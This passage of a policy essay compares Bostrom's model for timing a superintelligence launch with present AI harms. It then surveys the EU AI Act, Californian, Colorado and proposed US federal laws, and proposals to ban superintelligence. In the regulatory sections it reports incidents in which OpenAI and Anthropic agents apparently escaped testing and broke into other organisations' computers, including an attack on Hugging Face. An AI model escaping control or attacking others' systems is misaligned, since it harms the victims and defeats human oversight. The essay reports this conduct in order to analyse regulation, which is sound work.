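He also doubts that the calculations reflect what people want. If someone asked ordinary people what risk of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, he expects most would reject the question rather than answer 95 percent, 20 percent or even 1 percent. Many also care about what happens after their deaths. Bostrom includes concern for relatives, but only living ones, and argues that people's love for their grandchildren favours a later launch and their love for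 their grandparents an earlier one, so the two roughly cancel.

Häggström's strongest point is that launching superintelligence requires consent from the people it would affect. A surgeon needs the patient's permission even if the operation would clearly lengthen the patient's life, and a launch would affect everyone. Häggström admits that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, so he asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom doesn't discuss consent in the paper.

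Bostrom answered a similar objection on LessWrong. He said the patient presumably makes the final decision, but someone can still analyse the risks to inform it. He also expects that the process that actually decides the future of AI will not be fully legitimate, so he thinks it is useful to know which way people might want to nudge it. This is a fair defence of doing the analysis, but it leaves open who may make the decision.

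### Killing 97 percent of people to help the rest

A reader drew a more disturbing conclusion from one of Bostrom's footnotes, which says that the probability of doom can also stand for the expected share of people who die. Suppose a superintelligence would certainly kill 97 percent of people and give the other 3 percent 1,400 years each. The average would be 0.03 × 1,400, or 42 years. Because this is slightly more than the baseline of 40, it would count as an improvement in the simplest model, though most people would find it horrifying.

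The reader then argued that, for anyone who cares at all about the future, a 97 percent chance of killing everyone is even worse than killing 97 percent of people, because the survivors could have children and rebuild. The same comparison applies to the more realistic models. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 5 percent a year, people maximize their life expectancy by launching while the risk is still 32 percent.

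Bostrom replied that he had not called a 97 percent risk acceptable. The simplest model shows only the effect on life expectancy, and his later models take more into account. He also suggested two moral differences between the cases. Actively killing people may be worse than allowing technology to progress, even if the numbers are the same. And a lottery in which most people die and a few live for centuries produces extreme inequality, even if everyone starts with the same chance.

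His first reply is right about what the model shows. The moral differences are plausible, but none of the formulas includes them, which is a reason not to use the models to choose a launch date. The distinction between killing and allowing progress is also less comforting when someone has to decide to launch a system they believe has a 32 percent chance of killing everyone.

### Present harm and extinction under both views

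The same method can compare a present harm with the risk of extinction. Suppose a government can spend $10 million on one of two projects. Checking hospital and benefits software would almost certainly save 400 lives. Safety research would lower the probability of extinction by Δp. These figures are invented. The table shows how many lives the research would save in expectation, using eight billion people now alive and the 10<sup>16</sup> future lives behind Bostrom's 2013 claim:

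| Reduction in the risk of extinction (Δp) | Counting only people now alive | Counting future people too | Which project saves more lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 8,000 | 10 billion | Research on both views |
| 1 in 100 million | 80 | 100 million | Software checks if only the living count, research if future people count too |
| 1 in 100 trillion | 0.00008 | 100 | Software checks on both views |

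If only people now alive count, the research is better when Δp is above 1 in 20 million. If future people count equally, it is better when Δp is above 1 in 25 trillion. The choice of values therefore changes the ranking only when Δp is between those limits. People with the same values can still choose differently if they disagree about Δp.

The range between the limits is so wide because 10<sup>16</sup> is so large. With Δp at 1 in 100 million, someone would have to value a future life at less than about 1/300,000 of a present one to prefer the software checks. But that assumes humanity survives for a very long time after avoiding this extinction. If other dangers still had a 1 percent chance of ending humanity each year, humanity could expect to last only another 100 years. With eight billion people at a time, each living 80 years, that is ten billion future lives. The research would then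 save 100 future lives and 80 present ones, and the software checks would be better even on the impersonal view. So someone who puts extinction first because of the distant future also has to believe that the future will become much safer, as Bostrom thinks it would after a successful launch.

Counting years of life instead of lives changes the comparison less than one might expect, because both the people whom the safety research saves and a patient whom the software checks keep alive until the launch might live for 1,400 years. But a family that gets its benefits back would gain no such extra years, so counting years would largely miss the harm in the Dutch scandal.

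Counting only the living also doesn't always put present harm first. In Bostrom's model without discounting, if the risk is 5 percent and falls by a tenth each year, people gain most by launching superintelligence at once. Someone who accepted those assumptions might want to spend the $10 million on getting superintelligence sooner rather than on either project.

On the impersonal view, present harm can matter because it affects the risk of extinction. Suppose the software checks also made public institutions slightly more resilient, as Kasirzadeh's argument about accumulating damage suggests, and so lowered that risk by one in a trillion. With 10<sup>16</sup> future lives, that would save 10,000 lives in expectation, 25 times as many as the checks save directly.

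## The EU AI Act and American AI laws: which risks they put first

Lawmakers have to set priorities even though people disagree about whose lives count and how likely extinction is. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 covers both kinds of risk, with separate duties for each. American states have passed narrower laws, most of which deal with one kind of risk, and Congress is still debating a national law on the most advanced models.

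### Banned and high-risk uses in the EU

Most of the AI Act sorts systems by what people use them for. It bans a few uses, and the first bans took effect in February 2025. They cover systems that exploit a person's age or disability in ways likely to cause serious harm, most software that reads the emotions of employees or students, and social scoring that leads to unjustified treatment. Police may not use AI to predict from a personality profile alone that someone will commit a crime. According to Tech Jacks Solutions' *EU AI Act Digital Omnibus*, legislators agreed in 2026 to ban "nudification" apps, which make fake nude pictures of real people.

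High-risk uses are legal but come with duties. Euronews (2025) lists analysing CVs, evaluating school exams and assessing loan applications as examples. Decisions about public benefits also count as high-risk uses. Developers of these systems have to check their training data for bias, make the system keep records of what it does, and design it so that a person can understand and override its results. A public body has to assess how such a system could affect people's rights before using it.

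These duties address much of what went wrong in the Dutch benefits scandal, where officials could not see why the model had selected a family. But the duties would not have made officials apply benefits law less strictly.

The high-risk duties are not yet in force. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) noted that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect six days earlier. It postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, such as lifts. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that legislators wanted companies to have the technical standards and guidelines before the duties began. Until then, a benefits office must still obey data protection law, which the Dutch regulator used in 2020.

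The amendment may also help developers find bias. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that it gives them a wider legal basis for processing personal data for that purpose. The researchers who studied the American hospital algorithm could measure its bias only because they knew each patient's race.

### General-purpose models with systemic risk

The Act regulates the most powerful general-purpose models whatever people use them for. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each word fragment in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion fragments would need

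6 × 10<sup>11</sup> × 1.5 × 10<sup>13</sup> = 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations

and fall just below the threshold. A model with a trillion parameters and the same data would need ten times as many and be well above it.

The EU AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to test them, including by attacking them to find weaknesses, to assess and reduce the risks, to protect the models from theft, and to report serious incidents. A 2025 code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply, lists four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. European regulation therefore already deals with loss of control, the failure Bostrom fears, although the Act does not mention superintelligence.

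These duties began in August 2025 for new models, and developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce them by demanding information, evaluating models and restricting their sale. It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### Does the Act cover an escape during testing?

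The Commission's first big case concerns the OpenAI and Anthropic agents that broke into other organizations' computers. In *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, Constantin (2026) reports that both companies had voluntarily given documents to the Commission's AI Office, which found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that the office's first requests dealt with security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

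On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the investigations could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent the requests and was assessing the replies.

The companies may have a defence, because the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers think this exemption covers the incidents, but people familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The exemption does not apply to testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as trying out a system outside the laboratory to gather data. An accidental escape does not fit that definition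 well. The Commission would probably have a stronger case if a model was already on sale when it attacked someone.

If the companies are right, the Act has a serious gap. Bostrom's argument applies even if nobody sells a superintelligence, because a model could escape during training or testing, as OpenAI's agents did.

### Three Californian bills

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill dealing with catastrophes, in September 2024. In the autumn of 2025 he signed two other AI safety bills, SB 53, which succeeded SB 1047 and also deals with catastrophes, and SB 243, which deals with companion chatbots.

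| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | SB 243 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models that took over 10<sup>26</sup> operations and $100 million to train | Developers of models that took over 10<sup>26</sup> operations, with more duties if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | Companies that run companion chatbots, whatever their size |
| Main duties | Write a safety plan, pay for yearly outside audits, be able to shut the model down, and hold it back if the risk of mass harm is unreasonable | Publish a safety plan and follow it, publish a report on each new model, and report serious incidents to the state | Tell users that the chatbot is an AI, have a procedure for users who mention suicide, and remind known minors every three hours to take a break |
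| Maximum penalty | For the worst violations, 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, then 30% for repeats | $1 million per violation | Users can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is more |
| Status | Vetoed | In force since January 2026 | In force since January 2026 |

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly because he thought a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill took no account of whether a model made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. When he signed SB 53, he said it balanced protecting communities with letting the AI industry thrive.

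SB 53 uses the same computing threshold as SB 1047, so Newsom's worry about smaller models applies to it too. The bills differ more in what developers have to do. SB 1047 would have required them to hold back a model that posed an unreasonable risk and to be able to switch it off completely. SB 53 requires them to publish a plan and follow it, but the state does not decide whether the plan is good enough.

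SB 53 also narrowly defines the incidents that developers must report. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The attack on Hugging Face physically injured nobody, so OpenAI would probably not have had to report it as a loss of control.

Newsom signed SB 243 two weeks after SB 53, when families were already suing Character.AI over their children's deaths. He said that without guardrails, technology could "exploit, mislead, and endanger our kids". That day he also vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that could foreseeably harm them. He feared the bill might lead to a total ban on these chatbots for minors. For both kinds of risk, he accepted disclosure and some precautions but rejected a bill that could have kept a product off the market.

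California's penalties are small by European standards. A company with annual sales of $50 billion could face an EU fine of up to $1.5 billion, but at most $1 million for a single violation of SB 53. SB 243 could cost a company more than $1,000 in total, because thousands of users might sue.

### Colorado's law on discrimination by algorithms

In 2024 Colorado passed a broad law against discrimination by AI in decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, loans and health care. It required the developers of such systems and the organizations using them to take reasonable care to prevent this discrimination. The law never took effect. Legislators postponed it, and the state then repealed and replaced it on 14 May 2026, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). The replacement, SB 26-189, takes effect on 1 January 2027. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines,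 Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) says it moves the focus from the technology to the results that AI systems produce.

The state's draft rules include "meaningful human review" of automated decisions. That would help a family wrongly refused a benefit only if the reviewer could change the result and, unlike the Dutch officials, see the reasons for it.

It is unclear how strictly Colorado will enforce the new law. The attorney general plans to focus first on "egregious and intentional violations". Writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, Crenshaw (2026) complains in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that this promise does not bind the state, and asks for at least twelve more months to comply. Mills (2026) reports in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that the state has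 suspended enforcement because Elon Musk's company xAI challenged the earlier law in court in April.

### The FRONTIER Act

The main AI safety bill before Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced with four colleagues in July 2026. According to Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a developer's duties would grow with its size:

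- Any company that trains a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations would publish a report on each new model it deploys and tell the government about critical safety incidents.
- A company with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also publish and follow a safety plan, and pay for a yearly audit.
- A company with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also hire a licensed outside organization to assess its safety work continuously.

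The bill defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. In that incident, an AI model must have helped with certain weapons, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control. The definition covers disasters far smaller than extinction, so someone who rejects Bostrom's forecast could still support the bill.

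The licensed assessors would check whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. For example, a model worth $100 billion to society, whose only possible catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, would pass if the chance of that catastrophe were below 1 percent. The test is much harder to apply to extinction, because the answer depends on how much a future life counts.

The secretary of commerce could also suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A first order would last up to 45 days. After a written finding, the secretary could issue a 90-day order, renewable if the danger continued. Each violation of an order could cost a company $10 million a day. The orders could cover training and internal use, so the government could act before a company put a dangerous model on sale. Unlike under SB 53, loss of control would also count as a critical incident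 even if nobody was hurt.

The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has weaknesses that are less obvious in its summary. The regulator could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, even if better methods made smaller models dangerous. People harmed in a catastrophe could sue a licensed assessor only for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* adds that the bill would give employees no way to report violations. King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, still calls the bill the most promising proposal so far, partly because the assessors could update their methods without a new act of Congress.

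The incidents of July 2026 strengthened the case for a bill. Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that after the OpenAI attack, one sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted to add rules on containing models. The House has moved slowly. In mid-September, Saxena (2026) noted in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the eleven had reached the House floor.

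### Anthropic's draft and its critics

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Like the FRONTIER Act, it requires outside evaluations and uses the figures of 50 casualties and $1 billion in damage. The two bills differ most in who evaluates the models and who can stop them.

Evaluators under Anthropic's draft bill would not need a licence. They would register with the Commerce Department, and the companies they evaluated could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, expects such evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least troublesome audits. Companies would also pay assessors under the FRONTIER Act, but an assessor could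 lose its licence if it approved a model that turned out to be unsafe.

The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before it could block a model under Anthropic's draft bill. Hashim (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the court would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators. It would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objects that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of not blocking it.

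A court hearing protects companies from a government that wants to punish them for political reasons. Hashim thinks Anthropic wrote the draft with that risk in mind, because the executive branch had already targeted the company. But a hearing could be too slow in an emergency. OpenAI's agents organized their attack on Hugging Face in less than a week, and a court might still have been reviewing the first filings by then.

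Hashim also says the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, containment failures and the automation of AI research. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the draft did not include everything the company wanted in law. He admitted that its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that a company that circulates a bill is telling Congress what it would accept, so a weak draft makes a weak law more likely.

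### Overriding the states

Both federal drafts, like several earlier proposals, would override some state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Donald Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. In June 2026 Obernolte and Trahan published a longer draft, the Great American AI Act, which would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged it the best federal safety framework so far but thought the freeze would make it do more harm than good.

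The narrower FRONTIER Act would override state requirements for catastrophic-risk reports, audits and incident reporting, including those in SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois. States could keep their laws protecting children and regulating how organizations use AI, so SB 243 and Colorado's new law should mostly survive.

The Trump administration has targeted a different kind of law. Its July 2026 proposal on state AI laws specifically mentioned Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which the state had already repealed, as Sequeira (2026) reports in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*.

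Trump's statements have varied. In June 2026 he signed an order creating voluntary federal reviews of new advanced models, according to Mollenkamp of CQ-Roll Call. The Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026) that in September he dismissed fears of AI destroying humanity. Three weeks later he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, as Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). He seems willing to accept some precautions but not strict duties for companies.

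Federal agencies can act without a new law. The Federal Trade Commission confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy, and later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The FTC is relying on its existing power over unfair or deceptive practices. It could use that power against a company that misled customers about its safeguards, but the power applies less clearly to a danger that a company has disclosed honestly.

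### Proposals to ban superintelligence

If Bostrom's premises are right and nobody knows how to make a superintelligence safe, the most direct policy is not to build one. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support for doing it. Russell, Hinton and Bengio signed it. The requirement of public support is close to Häggström's demand for the consent of the people a launch would affect. The statement does not explain how to recognize a project that is about to create a superintelligence, or who would stop it.

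In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a treaty that puts all large collections of advanced AI chips under international supervision. They suggest monitoring anyone who owns more than a set number of chips, perhaps as few as eight of the best from 2024. They would also ban research into more efficient training methods and have governments ready to destroy any data centre that breaks the rules. Researchers at their institute, MIRI, later drafted an agreement that would prohibit training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

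They set the limits so low because they think nobody can tell in advance which model will be the dangerous one. Someone who gives Bostrom's conclusion a 5 percent chance of being true could support the Future of Life Institute's statement and still find this treaty excessive.

A rough calculation suggests that a limit of 10<sup>24</sup> training operations would be hard to enforce. One of the best chips of 2024 can do about 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second in training. Eight of them would take about ten years to reach the limit, but a hidden cluster of 1,000 would take only a month. Such a cluster uses roughly as much electricity as a thousand American homes, so inspectors could easily miss it among ordinary factories and offices. They would have to track the chips from the few plants that make them.

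Better training methods would make the limit less effective. If training became three times as efficient each year, after three years a run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations would achieve what takes 2.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> today. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want to restrict research as well, but governments would find ideas much harder to track than chips. A ban on publishing such research would also restrict scientists' freedom and could hamper work on safety.

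A government might also cheat because it expected to control the superintelligence itself. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that nobody would control it, so cheating would be suicidal. A government that believes them has good reason to comply, but their argument will not deter a government that doesn't. Threatening to bomb a nuclear power's data centres could also start the kind of catastrophe the treaty is meant to prevent.

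The other main objection is that a ban would delay cures, and people would die as a result. Bostrom's timing model estimates this harm for people now alive, although it probably overstates the harm of short delays. Supporters of a ban reply that narrow systems could provide many of the benefits. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took far less than 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train. But today's leading general-purpose models took far more than that, and under MIRI's draft nobody could train their successors. People would therefore lose some benefits from systems well short of superintelligence.

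### Did one kind of risk crowd out the other?

The table sorts the main duties by the risk they address. Neither the EU nor Congress has adopted a ban on superintelligence.

| Duty | Risk it addresses | When it applies | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU bans on certain uses | Manipulation, unfair treatment and surveillance | First bans since February 2025 | Mainly national authorities |
| EU duties for high-risk uses | Unsafe or unfair decisions | From December 2027 or August 2028 | Mainly national authorities |
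| EU duties for models with systemic risk | Large-scale harm, including loss of control | Since August 2025, with enforcement since August 2026 | European Commission |
| California's SB 53 | Catastrophe | Since January 2026 | State attorney general |
| California's SB 243 | Harm to chatbot users, especially children | Since January 2026 | Injured users, through the courts |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | Unfair automated decisions | From January 2027, if the state enforces it | State attorney general |
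| FRONTIER Act | Catastrophe | Not yet law | Commerce Department, with federal and state attorneys general |

The European Commission can already fine developers of advanced AI models, but the duties that would protect a family from faulty benefits software do not start until December 2027. Legislators delayed those duties because the standards were not ready and they wanted to reduce the burden on companies. They did not cite extinction risk as a reason, and the same amendment added a ban on fake nude pictures. The dates are therefore weak evidence that concern about extinction has crowded out attention to present harms.

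In the United States, people who want less regulation have resisted laws on both catastrophe and present harm. Newsom vetoed the stricter bill on catastrophe and the stricter bill on children's chatbots. xAI, business groups and the Trump administration opposed Colorado's rules. The FRONTIER Act would override California's law on catastrophe but mostly spare its law on chatbots. If fear of extinction were crowding out concern about present harm, we would expect the law on catastrophe to be spared and the law on chatbots to be overridden.

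However, readers cannot tell from laws how much time legislators spent on each subject or which bills they never wrote. The FRONTIER Act does not help people wrongly accused of fraud on the basis of an algorithm, and a committee working on it has less time for benefits software. For now, Americans harmed by such software must rely mostly on state laws and older anti-discrimination laws.
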